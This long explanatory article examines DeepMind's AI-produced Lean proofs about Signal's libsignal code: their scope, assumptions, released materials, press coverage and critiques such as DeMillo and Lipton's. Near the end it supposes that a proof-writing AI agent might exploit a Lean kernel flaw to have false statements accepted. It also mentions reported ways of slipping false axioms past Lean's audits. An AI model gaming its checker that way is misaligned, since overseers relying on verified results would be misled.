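| Forward secrecy | Keys stolen now do not reveal earlier messages | Computational | Classical |
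| Post-compromise security | The conversation becomes secret again some time after a theft | Computational | Classical |
| Handshake secrecy | The key from the handshake stays secret | Symbolic | One who later gets a quantum computer |

"Classical" describes an attacker without a quantum computer. In the last row, "later" means that the attacker records the handshake today and breaks the elliptic curves years from now. A symbolic model can represent her with one added rule that lets her compute any Diffie-Hellman private key from its public key once the handshake is over. She can then compute DH1 to DH4, but no rule lets her derive SS, the ML-KEM secret. Signal's design does not protect against an attacker who already has a quantum computer during the handshake.

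Antipov notes that the proofs do not fully confirm post-quantum security. The gap is largest for the Triple Ratchet. Against a classical attacker, the Double Ratchet key alone can keep a message safe, so a theorem about classical attackers doesn't establish the benefit SPQR was designed to provide.

The 2024 computational proof of PQXDH by Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues covers the same future quantum attacker as DeepMind's handshake theorem and proves more about that attacker. However, it concerns a handwritten model of the handshake, so DeepMind's theorem proves more about the program itself.

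Antipov says that recovery after a key theft holds under certain conditions. Unconditional recovery could not be proved for libsignal, because Signal's design does not guarantee recovery from an attacker who actively uses the stolen keys.

The team also found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, none of which was a fault in Signal's code. Proofs in cryptography papers are mostly written for human readers, who accept a step when it looks plausible, while Lean rejects a proof until every case is filled in. Finding 15 problems in one published analysis is a fair argument for checking such proofs by machine.

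### Two old bugs put back

The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it covered. This leaves some doubt about whether the specifications were strict enough, because a theorem that was too weak would also have been proved without revealing any vulnerabilities.

To test this, the researchers reintroduced two bugs that Signal had fixed long before, each in a separate test build. The first caused the program to save a session in an unsafe state. The second broke a check on a public key when two parties reconnected. Ordinary use tends not to reveal either kind of bug. For each bug, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty program violates one of the symbolic security theorems.

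The agents proved that the buggy programs are insecure, and the kernel checked those proofs too. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the programs secure. When agents cannot prove a theorem, it may be false, or they may not have been clever enough or may have run out of time. *WIRED*, in the passage that Schneier quotes, reports that AlphaProof Code showed the old versions "could not be formally verified", which might suggest that the agents only failed to find a proof.

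The test mainly checks the specifications. If a security theorem had remained true with the bug in place, it would have been too weak to rule out a mistake that Signal's programmers had made. Programmers check their test suites in a similar way, by deliberately inserting faults and seeing whether any test fails.

However, two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance. People who know about a past bug tend to write a specification that rules it out. A harder test would be to have outsiders insert bugs after the specifications were final, without telling the team what or where they were. The violations EconoTimes reports are also all of symbolic theorems, so they are only indirect evidence about the computational theorems, which have their own definitions of security and could be too weak in different ways.

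### What the proofs leave out and take for granted

The proofs cover a conversation between two people who each use one device. They do not cover group chats, which Signal encrypts with a separate scheme and which the researchers left for later work. They also do not cover people who use Signal on a phone and a laptop at once. When a recipient does this, the sender's phone encrypts a separate copy of each message for each of the recipient's devices. Antipov points to a known attack in which someone links an extra device to a victim's account without breaking any cryptography. The sender's phone then correctly encrypts a copy of each message for the intruder's device too.

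The proofs also don't cover key generation. All the theorems assume that Mallory cannot predict private keys. If a phone's source of random numbers were faulty, she might be able to compute Alice's keys, and nothing else in the program would stop her from reading the messages. Recovery after a theft is especially sensitive to this, because A4 was safe only as long as Mallory could not predict Alice's new key pair.

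The researchers also left out side channels, such as leaks through timing or power use. Cryspen proved secret independence for its ML-KEM source code, but a compiler can undo that protection. DeepMind worked on compiled code, so it could in principle have checked whether the protection survived, but none of its theorems addresses this.

The proofs also leave out the Android and iOS apps around libsignal, which store the chat history, show notifications, and tell the user when a contact's identity key has changed. They do not assess the automatic key verification that Signal added in August 2026. The app and Alice still have to establish whether an identity key is really Bob's.

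Even within this scope, like earlier proofs about Signal, the theorems assume that the cryptographic building blocks are secure. A breakthrough against elliptic curves or ML-KEM could make the theorems worthless in practice, even though they would still be formally correct.

A less routine assumption concerns Signal's identity keys, which Signal uses for both signing and Diffie-Hellman. The earlier CryptoVerif proofs sidestepped this dual use. DeepMind did not change libsignal, so a computational theorem about its code needs some assumption that covers both uses together. That assumption deserves a cryptographer's scrutiny.

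The proofs depend on the 26,000 trusted lines and on Lean's kernel. An error is least likely in the kernel, since other people use and test it constantly. The AArch64 semantics is more likely to contain one, but ARM documents the processor's behaviour in detail, and engineers can check this kind of model against real chips. A serious mistake would be hardest to notice in the security specifications, which have no such reference.

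### The claim to be first

Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect "protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code" of a widely used implementation. Each part of that description excludes some earlier work.

"Protocol-level" excludes proofs about single algorithms. *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* describes how Apple verified its own implementations of ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA, including hand-tuned optimisations. Microsoft has done similar work on SymCrypt, which protects operating systems and cloud services. Both libraries are very widely used, but the proofs show that the code computes what the standard prescribes and don't cover an attacker who steals keys mid-conversation.

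"Unmodified" excludes projects in which researchers wrote a new program in order to verify it. The best-known is miTLS, an implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic. Its developers connected security proofs to running code more than ten years ago, but they designed the code for that purpose, and most of the web kept using other implementations. The 2017 ProScript version of Signal was also written to be verified. Programs written with a proof in mind are much easier to verify. Tools that translate Rust for a proof assistant tend to handle only part of the language, so programmers may have to change their code first. Working on machine code avoids this, because all of libsignal compiles to the same few kinds of instruction.

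The word "connecting" excludes Cryspen's work on SPQR, which did not fully link the protocol model to the Rust code.

That leaves CryptoBap, which Nasrabadi describes as a framework for "verifying security properties directly on the machine code of protocol implementations". That description nearly fits DeepMind's project too. The terms "unmodified" and "widely used" don't exclude CryptoBap's analysis of WhatsApp Desktop. In one sense, that analysis was closer to what people use, because it started from the program file that Meta distributes, while DeepMind compiled libsignal's unmodified source code into its own test program.

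The proofs differ in how much of the program's behaviour they take into account. The forward-secrecy proof for WhatsApp abstracts away the effects of memory, which is a serious simplification for a theorem about stolen keys because old keys can survive in memory by mistake. DeepMind's theorems rest on a semantics of the instructions, and Lean's kernel checks the argument from there up to the security property. This is a real advance, and it makes the paper's claim defensible if "connecting" means a proof without such a simplification, though the abstract does not state that condition.

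According to VPNLab.io, DeepMind also makes a broader claim, that this is the first formal verification, by any method, of the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol. That is hard to accept, because miTLS is a verified implementation of TLS, one of the most widely deployed protocols. The broader claim also leaves out that the project built in part on earlier formal work on Signal that people had done without AI.

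## What was published and what was held back

On 10 November 2026, DeepMind published an announcement, a paper and a GitHub repository called code-verification, which holds the Lean work. No public account describes DeepMind releasing the agents that wrote the Lean work.

### The paper and the repository

The paper is available as a web page and a PDF. Besides the theorems, it describes AlphaProof Code's four parts and has a section on using the system in practice. Another section, on the trusted base, covers what must be trusted for the proofs to hold. Two appendices cover the symbolic and computational proofs in detail.

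Chaudhuri and colleagues write in their abstract that their "Lean development is available". A Lean development normally means the full set of Lean files, which here would be the specifications, the AArch64 semantics and the proofs. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* already linked to the proofs on GitHub on the day of the announcement. *WIRED*, in the passage that Schneier quotes, wrote that the researchers "are releasing the specification and proof", which could be read as a plan, but neither account mentions a part that would follow later.

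The terms of use are less clear. EconoTimes reports that DeepMind released the materials for public use, and Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) describes them as open-sourced, but neither names a licence. Without one, GitHub's terms let people view the files in a public repository and copy them within the site, but copyright still restricts publishing a modified version elsewhere. This matters much more to a company that wants to build a product on the processor model than to someone who only wants to recheck the proofs. The compiled program is covered separately by Signal's licence for libsignal, the GNU Affero General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a compiled copy to make the source code available too.

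Coverage up to 17 November, when Schneier's post appeared, mentions no corrections or later additions to the files. Anyone who relies on a theorem should still note which snapshot of the repository they used. If DeepMind changed a definition and the agents repaired the proofs, a theorem could mean something different under the same name and wording.

| Item | Public? | What an outsider can do with it, or could if it were public |
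|---|---|---|
| Security specifications | Yes | Judge whether the theorems say what users need |
| AArch64 semantics | Yes | Test it against real chips, or use it for other programs |
| Lean proofs | Yes | Recheck them without trusting DeepMind |
| Agents' software and prompts | No release reported | Repeat the work, or extend it to new versions of libsignal |
| Gemini Carbon's weights | No | Run the same model independently of Google |
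| Computing cost | No figure reported | Compare the method with paying human experts |

### Reading the statements

The trusted part is about 26,000 lines, or 0.4 percent of the size of the proofs. One person would need 40 working days to read it at 650 lines a day, the demanding pace calculated earlier for DeepMind's own reviewers.

Reading only the ten theorems would be much quicker, but a theorem's meaning depends on the definitions beneath it. The following Lean code, which is an illustration and not taken from the release, defines secrecy in a very small symbolic model:

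```lean
inductive Msg
  | atom (n : Nat)
  | enc (key body : Msg)

inductive Knows (sent : Msg → Prop) : Msg → Prop
  | hear {m} : sent m → Knows sent m
  | decrypt {k m} : Knows sent (.enc k m) → Knows sent k → Knows sent m

def Secret (sent : Msg → Prop) (m : Msg) : Prop := ¬ Knows sent m
```

A message is either a basic item, such as a key or a text, or an encryption of one message under another. Mallory knows whatever travels over the network (`hear`), and if she knows both an encrypted message and its key, she knows the contents (`decrypt`). A message is secret if she cannot learn it by these rules.

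Without the line that begins with `decrypt`, Lean would still accept the file, and a theorem that A1 is secret would have the same wording. But Mallory could not decrypt anything, even with the right key, so a program that sent the key along with every encrypted message would count as secure. Someone who saw only the theorem could not detect this. DeepMind's definitions are far larger, and a missing rule would be harder to notice, so publishing them matters at least as much as publishing the proofs.

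Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to write, the hard part becomes the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that this part still needs experts, but the example above supports their argument.

### Rechecking the proofs

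Ganglani (2026) points out in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that because Lean is open source, outsiders can recheck the proofs with a standard kernel instead of taking DeepMind's word for them. Rechecking also takes much less computation than finding the proofs did, because a checker only has to go through the proofs that worked, without repeating the agents' search and its presumably many failed attempts.

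A successful build is only the first step. Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem. For the toy theorem about decryption in the first section, the command is:

```lean
#print axioms round_trip
```

Lean's output shows that `round_trip` does not depend on any axioms. If someone had replaced the proof with the placeholder `sorry`, the file would still compile, with a warning, but the output would include the axiom `sorryAx`. Most serious Lean proofs use a few standard axioms, and anyone checking a proof should look for others in the list. One that may appear comes from a shortcut that lets compiled code do a long calculation, whose result the kernel accepts without repeating the work. The shortcut is tempting in proofs about machine code, which involve a lot of arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, but it requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

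The kernel itself can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a fault that could let the kernel accept a false statement. De Moura published a postmortem on it in August 2026. Checking proofs with a second kernel is a good defence, because two separately written programs are unlikely to share the same fault. Slides from Lean (2026) list three alternatives to the standard C++ kernel: nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. A public website hosts independent kernels, and anyone can submit another. A slower kernel might struggle with 6.5 million lines, but checking even some of the theorems this way would help.

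Publishing the files does not mean anyone will do these checks. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. According to Xena, AI-written Lean needs certain tests before people rely on it, and a month after the release nobody had systematically run them on that collection.

### Matching the proofs to libsignal

Rechecking shows that the theorems hold for the program described in the Lean files. Someone also has to confirm that this program is libsignal. The direct way is to recompile the same source code and compare the result with the verified file byte by byte.

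An exact match requires the same compiler version and settings, because small differences can change which instructions the compiler chooses and where it puts them. News reports give the library version and say the team used the standard Rust compiler, but this is not enough to guarantee a match. Build instructions or a full record of the settings would make this check much easier.

If the files did not match, the theorems would still be true of the program in the Lean files, but outsiders would have to trust DeepMind's word that this program came from Signal's unmodified code. The code being unmodified is an important part of the claim to be first.

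### Building on the processor model

The AArch64 semantics is probably the most reusable part of the release, because it describes the processor, not Signal. In principle, researchers could use it to reason about any program compiled for the same instruction set. But a model developed for one program may lack instructions that the program never uses, so a new project might have to extend it.

An open-source project called *LNSym* built such a model in Lean before DeepMind did. It simulates programs for Armv8, the version of the ARM architecture that introduced AArch64. On a computer with an AArch64 processor, its standard build command also runs conformance tests, which run instructions on the real chip and in the model and compare the results.

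Take the instruction `add w0, w1, w2`, which adds two 32-bit numbers. The name `w0` refers to the lower half of the 64-bit register `x0`. On a real processor, writing to `w0` also sets the upper half of `x0` to zero, which is easy to forget when writing a model. To test for this, fill `x0` with ones, put 2 in `w1` and 3 in `w2`, and run the instruction:

| | `x0` afterwards, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
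| Real processor | `0000000000000005` |
| Model that leaves the upper half alone | `ffffffff00000005` |

A proof that used the faulty model could reach a wrong conclusion about any later step that reads all of `x0`. Outsiders with ordinary ARM computers can run thousands of such tests on DeepMind's semantics without knowing any cryptography.

Tolmach and Klaus suggest other uses for formal models, such as providing the expected answers when developers test a program on random inputs. A model can do this only if it can run, and some formal descriptions cannot.

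### The agents, the model and the cost

The paper describes the agents. Reports on the release mention specifications, theorems and proofs, but not the agents' code or prompts. Google does not publish the weights of its Gemini models, so nobody outside the company can run Gemini Carbon independently.

These omissions weaken the claims about the method, but not the theorems. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that AI can make formal verification "practical for real-world systems", but outsiders cannot test this while the computing cost is undisclosed. Outsiders also cannot check how much the agents depended on the specialists who guided them, or whether the system would do as well on a program that DeepMind had not chosen.

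Without the agents, it will also be harder for others to update the proofs for later versions of libsignal. Even a small change to the source can move functions to new addresses in the compiled file, and proofs that depend on the old addresses then need repair. DeepMind could presumably run its agents again, but anyone else would need their own AI tools to maintain 6.5 million lines that no person wrote.

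Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, used the publicly available model Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software library in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but say that a run like this does not prove the code correct. Maintaining DeepMind's proofs would be harder than finding bugs, because every theorem must still hold after the program changes.

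DeepMind took a similar approach earlier in 2026 with AlphaProof Nexus, a system for proving mathematical statements. It published the proofs in a repository called alphaproof-nexus-results but reportedly not the framework that produced them. Withholding the framework has fewer consequences in mathematics, because a proved theorem stays proved and mathematicians can often recognise its statement from a few lines. A proof about libsignal 0.105.4 becomes less useful with each new version, and its statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. But the Signal release gives outsiders more to build on, because it includes a processor model they can apply to other software.

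### Conflicting figures and wrong links

The announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri gives two line counts. The lower one, "over three million", is in the short description that search engines and social networks can show beside a link, so some people will have seen only that number. The page's timestamps show a change 78 minutes after publication, but the lower figure remained. The paper's count of about 6.5 million is the one to use.

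Accounts also differ about the one percent that the agents flagged for human review. DeepMind said one percent of the "codebase", which *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* takes to mean the lines of proof. Newzroom dot Africa says at one point that the agents asked humans to resolve about one percent of issues, which would be a different quantity and wrongly suggests that the agents left some of the proofs unfinished.

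The same article links to the wrong repositories instead of the correct one, code-verification. Its link to the proofs leads to alphaproof-nexus-results, and its link to the technical paper leads to formal-conjectures, DeepMind's collection of mathematical conjectures in Lean. The article advises security teams to inspect the files, but anyone who followed its links would find nothing about Signal and might conclude that DeepMind had not released the proofs.

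## How Signal, cryptographers and formal-methods researchers responded

Signal welcomed the proofs. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said the work gave "even greater confidence" that the code protects users' privacy. Signal already had reason for confidence, because Cryspen had worked with it since 2023, as Bhargavan recounts, and Signal already ran machine-checked proofs about SPQR whenever its developers changed the code.

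Kret's remark most likely comes from DeepMind's announcement or from press interviews rather than a separate Signal publication. The article lists four sources: DeepMind's announcement, its paper, its repository and a story on the news site 9to5Mac. If DeepMind printed the remark in its announcement, it had little reason to choose a lukewarm one. Kret wrote the PQXDH specification with Rolfe Schmidt, so he can judge the work but also has a stake in the result.

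EconoTimes paraphrases Kret as saying that the expanded verification increased his confidence. Neither article reports whether Signal's staff reviewed the 26,000 trusted lines or agree that the formal definitions capture what Signal promises its users. Neither mentions a plan to keep the proofs up to date as libsignal changes, which would be a stronger sign of trust than a quotation. In 2023 Signal revised its specification in response to the PQXDH analysis. This time DeepMind reported no new vulnerabilities, so Signal had nothing comparable to fix.

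The two articles quote nobody else at Signal, such as Schmidt or Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker.

### First reactions outside Signal

*WIRED* covered the project on the day of the announcement. In the passage that Schneier quotes, the magazine called it "a landmark development" and "further independent validation" of the cryptography behind Signal, Google Messages and WhatsApp. The researchers were independent of Signal, but they all worked for Google, whose own messaging app uses the Signal protocol, and they were demonstrating their company's AI system. This matters little for the theorems, which outsiders can recheck, but it matters more for claims about how practical the method is, because Google has not disclosed what it cost.

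Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer with a widely read security blog, responded on 17 November with a post made up mostly of links and quotations from *WIRED* and DeepMind. His only comment was "This seems like a good thing". Schneier has spent decades criticising weak security products, so even brief approval from him carries some weight, but he gave no opinion on the specifications or the proofs.

Four readers commented within three hours and raised most of the obvious objections. Their expertise is unknown, so their comments can be judged only on their arguments.

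EconoTimes, VPNLab.io and Antipov quote no cryptographer or formal-methods researcher from outside Google and Signal. They have no comment from the people best placed to assess the definitions, such as Bhargavan, Kobeissi and Cremers, who had all analysed Signal's protocol before. They also have none from de Moura and Tegmark, whose Signal Shot project had set out to connect protocol and code in a similar way.

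### Six million unread lines

Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, asked, "Who is going to read it all?" Robinson estimated that a 350-page paperback holds roughly 10,000 lines. By that measure, the proofs would fill 650 paperbacks, or more than 227,000 pages.

Lean's kernel checks every step of the proofs, so nobody has to read them to know that the theorems follow from the definitions. People do have to read the specifications and the processor model, which would fill fewer than three paperbacks. DeepMind had already given much the same answer in its announcement. Schneier quotes the company as saying that Lean checks the rest automatically, so its experts could focus "where human judgment matters most".

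But three paperbacks of formal definitions are still a lot to read, and they require much more care than novels because a single missing rule can make a theorem meaningless.

The specification could therefore be wrong even if every proof is right. DeepMind replies that human experts reviewed every specification, and that the theorems were strict enough to fail when the team reintroduced two old bugs. Both checks came from inside the project, so a published review of the definitions by an outside cryptographer would provide independent evidence.

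Robinson also doubted that language models work well on material unlike their training data. For the proofs, that would mainly waste computing time, since the kernel rejects bad attempts. The risk is more serious for the specifications, which AI models helped to write. A model trained on many textbook definitions of forward secrecy might produce a standard one where libsignal needs something slightly different, and only the human reviewers could catch the error.

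### Insecure phones

A commenter called JG6 wrote that without end-point security "you've got worse than nothing". The end point here is the phone, where messages exist in readable form. If Mallory installs spyware on Alice's phone at noon, instead of copying the keys and losing access, the spyware reads A4 from the screen as Alice types it, before libsignal encrypts it. Mallory then has the message even though DeepMind's theorems remain true. Post-compromise security protects Alice only after the intruder loses access.

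Robinson agreed with JG6 and argued that one strong link in a weak chain can do more harm than the weak links, presumably because people trust it and become careless. Robinson suggested encrypting messages on a separate device from the one that sends them, or even with pencil and paper, but accepted that most people would find this too inconvenient. Robinson also claimed, without giving a source, that Apple, Google and Microsoft have built unavoidable scanning of users' content into their operating systems. The general point doesn't depend on that claim, because an operating system can in principle read whatever an app displays.

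The commenters are right about phones, but "worse than nothing" goes too far. End-to-end encryption prevents anyone who controls or breaks into the server from reading everybody's messages at once. An attacker has to break into phones one at a time instead, which costs more and risks discovery. DeepMind's proofs support this protection against mass surveillance, but they cannot protect a person whose phone an attacker already controls.

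Signal's server also keeps some records despite the encryption. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), an article on the community site anoni.net, discusses DeepMind's announcement alongside a legal demand that Signal published on 3 November. In October, the US Attorney's Office in Washington had issued a grand jury subpoena that named four phone numbers, only one of which belonged to a Signal account. Signal handed over the time the user created the account and the date it last connected.

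Prosecutors got so little because Signal stores little about its users. How much it stores depends on server design and company policy, and DeepMind's proofs don't cover the servers. A messaging service could run the same verified encryption code and still keep a full log of who contacted whom.

The anoni.net article says readers do not need to change any settings, which is sensible because DeepMind analysed existing code without altering it.

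### Cost and scale

Another commenter, Rontea, praised the four-week result but expected full applications and large codebases to be the real challenge. Rontea wrote that finance, government and defence would watch whether the method becomes practical without prohibitive cost.

DeepMind concedes much of this. Chaudhuri said there was "a long distance to go" in scaling the method to "all the software of the world". That target is so distant that we would learn little about the method from missing it. Verifying the rest of Signal's app would be a more useful test. The proofs have about 46 lines per machine instruction, so a program a hundred times larger would need about 650 million lines, even if each instruction needed no more lines than before.

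Verifying other programs could well take more work, because DeepMind chose one with unusually clear security goals, which researchers had been refining for almost ten years. For most business software, nobody has written down what "secure" means in such detail, and agents cannot prove a property that no one has stated. Antipov adds that Google has not announced a commercial launch of AlphaProof Code, so organisations have no announced way to buy it for use on their own programs.

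The commenter dsanford0 was more optimistic and wanted much more formal verification, because AI now writes so much code, which might contain hidden prompts. The commenter also argued that many programs are simple finite-state machines and should be easy to verify. A turnstile, for example, is a finite-state machine with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it and a push locks it again, so a computer can check every case.

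The code that DeepMind verified is very different from the easy programs dsanford0 had in mind. A single 32-byte key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and a conversation can go on indefinitely. Secrecy also depends on what an attacker can work out from everything she has seen, which is harder to check than whether the program ever enters a forbidden state. Easy programs do exist, but success with Signal is not evidence that verification in general has become easy.

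### Headlines about WhatsApp

DeepMind proved theorems about a small test program that uses libsignal. Within a day, some news outlets had reported this as good news about WhatsApp.

9to5Mac's headline was "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure". In India's Telugu-language press, Andhrajyothy (2026) ran a headline that translates roughly as "Your WhatsApp chats are safe, Google DeepMind has proved". Both are wrong, because WhatsApp runs a modified copy of libsignal that DeepMind did not examine. DeepMind's proofs do not cover side channels even in Signal's own code, so readers who trusted these headlines might wrongly assume that DeepMind had ruled out leaks like the one Nasrabadi and colleagues found in WhatsApp Desktop.

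TecStudio's Brazilian headline, *Google DeepMind verifica segurança do protocolo usado por WhatsApp e Signal* (2026), appeared less than an hour after the announcement. It is easier to defend, since it refers to the security of "the protocol used by WhatsApp and Signal", and both apps do use it. But it names WhatsApp first and sits beside a picture of WhatsApp, so many readers would have taken it as news about that app.

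*WIRED*'s description of the work as validation for cryptography used on WhatsApp has a subtler form of the same problem. VPNLab.io argues that the proof "says nothing new about WhatsApp". A proof about a program gives some support to the design the program follows, and Signal and WhatsApp share much of that design. However, researchers had already published proofs about the design. DeepMind added a link to one compiled program, which WhatsApp does not run, so VPNLab.io is right that the proof adds nothing new about WhatsApp.

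Ferreira's (2026) headline for Tom's Hardware on 25 November, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, undersells the result by leaving out the code. A proof about the protocol would not have been new, because Kobeissi and others had produced such proofs in 2017. The summary below the headline calls a mathematical proof "one heck of a security blanket", which is fair enough as long as readers remember that DeepMind's proofs cover only part of the app.

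EconoTimes used a much more precise headline, which referred to a "compiled Signal harness". DeepMind did verify a harness, which is a small program that developers write to exercise a library, but few general readers would know the term.

Ganglani, on a personal blog, warned against another exaggeration, that DeepMind had shown Signal to have "zero bugs". The confidentiality game from the earlier account of the theorems shows why this does not follow. Imagine a faulty version of Alice's program that never sends anything. Mallory sees nothing that depends on the referee's coin, so she can only guess:

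Adv(Mallory) = | ½ − ½ | = 0

The useless program passes the confidentiality test. It also passes the authenticity test, because Bob's program can't accept a false message if it never receives any. A program can therefore have both security properties and still have a bug that loses messages. To rule out such a bug, someone would have to prove a further theorem, for example that Bob's program recovers every message that the network delivers intact.

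### DeMillo and Lipton on unread proofs

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) raised a more fundamental objection in November, that a machine-written argument people cannot read "fails to function as a proof at all". Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, were criticizing the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, including 162 that Lean had verified. They never mention Signal or DeepMind, but they draw on an argument they first made against program verification in 1979, and much of it is relevant to DeepMind's proofs.

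DeMillo and Lipton argue that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. They say AI has made proofs almost effortless to produce but no easier to understand, so a company that publishes hundreds at once uses up other people's limited attention.

They begin with specification. In 1750 Euler stated that every solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. His idea of such a solid left out cases that he had not considered:

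| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

Mathematicians needed another century of counterexamples and argument to find a definition that made the theorem true. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a machine can just as easily produce a flawless proof based on the wrong definition, and that people then need days to check whether the proof addresses the intended question.

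A theorem about messages between Alice's device and Bob's device doesn't establish that only Alice and Bob can read them, because an intruder could link an extra device to Bob's account. DeepMind states openly that its Signal proofs exclude multiple devices, so the theorem is not false. But researchers know about this case because people had already studied how attackers get into Signal accounts, and nobody can be sure that the list of exclusions includes every such case.

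The second part concerns the checker. Lean is itself software, and it depends on a compiler and an operating system, all written by fallible people. DeMillo and Lipton point to a series of faults that came to light in 2026. A report for Apart Research in May described ways to get false axioms and unverified code past Lean's auditing commands. Lean also accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The independent checker nanoda missed the errors too, because it had the same blind spots.

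That last detail weakens the case for relying on a second kernel, since separately written programs can share a mistaken design. This is particularly worrying when AI agents write the proofs. A human mathematician who found a flaw in Lean would probably report it, but an agent searching for anything the kernel will accept might use it. If the flaw let the agent prove even one false statement, it could then prove any other, including that libsignal is secure, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement.

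DeMillo and Lipton overstate the problem when they write that a reader must trust the language model's reasoning. Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof, so the reader does not have to trust the reasoning that produced it. If developers find and repair a flaw in the kernel, anyone can run DeepMind's files through the repaired version, while a theorem that depended on human referees would need new referees.

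In the third part, DeMillo and Lipton suppose that the specification and the checker are perfect, and ask what use the proof would be. Mathematicians read a proof to learn why something is true and to borrow its techniques. A proof that nobody can read provides only one bit of information, verified or not verified. DeMillo and Lipton compare this with knowing that a supercomputer can calculate π to the trillionth digit.

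### Programs and theorems

The utility argument is much weaker for software. Mathematicians often care more about the ideas in a proof than about whether the theorem is true. But Alice wants to know whether Mallory can read her messages, and a reliable "no" is valuable to her even if she never learns why or uses the proof's techniques.

People might also have eventually found readable proofs of OpenAI's theorems if it had not published its mathematics, whereas nobody was likely to write a readable proof about 140,000 machine instructions without AI. Signal's users would have continued to rely on testing, code review and proofs about parts of the system. An unread proof adds to those safeguards without replacing a better proof.

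Still, some of what DeMillo and Lipton value matters to engineers too. The researchers who analysed PQXDH in 2023 found that the handshake depended on details such as the byte that identifies a key's type. If DeepMind's proofs depend on similar details, they are somewhere in the 6.5 million lines. A short, readable account of these dependencies would help programmers see which harmless-looking changes to libsignal would be dangerous.

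In the original 1979 argument, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis held that formal verification of programs, "no matter how obtained", would never be as important to software engineering as proofs are to mathematics, partly because real programs inevitably change and have complex specifications. They objected to the idea that many proofs about individual algorithms would add up to a trustworthy proof about a large system. They did not object to the individual proofs, which people read and discuss like other mathematics.

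DeepMind's result counts against part of this. AlphaProof Code produced a single connected argument about a substantial program in four weeks, so size is no longer the barrier it was in 1979. The other two reasons have held up better. libsignal has continued to change, and the proofs apply to version 0.105.4. The 26,000 trusted lines also show how complex a specification can become, even for a program that only sets up one-to-one chats and exchanges messages.

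Two other papers from 2026 return to the 1979 debate. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) accepts that people decide together which theorems to believe, but argues that De Millo and colleagues "were wrong about where the social process would end up". One of its examples is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which ran from December 2020 to July 2022. Mathematicians used a machine to check Scholze's theorem because careful human reading had left him unsure of it. Cryptographers could use Lean in the same way. DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet, which suggests that human readers of security proofs need help.

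*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) interprets the 1979 paper in a way that is harder to refute. In this interpretation, De Millo and colleagues argued that checking is not what makes a result trustworthy, because trust comes from readers, who cannot trust what they cannot read. They did not deny that machines can check proofs correctly. For DeepMind's release, this means that trust has to come from people who read the specifications and the processor model, since those are the parts people can read.

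The same paper describes a separate objection by the philosopher James Fetzer, who joined the debate in 1988. Fetzer argued that a proof concerns an abstract description, while a program runs on a physical machine that may behave differently. This makes verified software less certain than verified mathematics, which does not depend on hardware. DeepMind's theorems could fail in practice if a real processor does not match the AArch64 model. Tests on real chips can reduce that risk but not remove it.

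DeMillo and Lipton end with a challenge to AI companies. They write that "GitHub is not an institution" and propose that a company choose one theorem and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and defend its definitions against questions from the floor. DeepMind could do something similar more easily than OpenAI could with 722 manuscripts, because DeepMind has ten theorems about one program and its authors include an established cryptographer, Jonathan Katz. The audience at a cryptography conference could ask which key thefts the post-compromise theorem allows, or what the proofs assume about Signal's double use of identity keys, and could judge the answers without reading the 6.5 million lines.

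## Outside checks and reuse up to December 2026

No public report up to 5 December 2026 mentions anyone outside Google rebuilding DeepMind's proofs, running them through an independent checker or reviewing the specifications. Someone may have done so privately, or raised a problem on the repository's GitHub page without writing about it elsewhere.

The only checks on record are DeepMind's own. AI Founders' Czech article *Agenti DeepMindu napsali 6,5 milionu řádků důkazů pro Signal* (2026) reports, based on an analysis by the website Developers Digest, that AlphaProof Code replays each proof in a clean environment. The system also bans `sorry` and `native_decide`, a shortcut that uses compiled code for long calculations. Anyone who compiled the files could confirm both bans by listing the axioms behind the ten theorems.

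### Buzzard's four questions

Two days after DeepMind's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published the Xena post on how to judge AI-written Lean. The post was about OpenAI's mathematics papers, not Signal, but its four questions apply to any large collection of Lean files.

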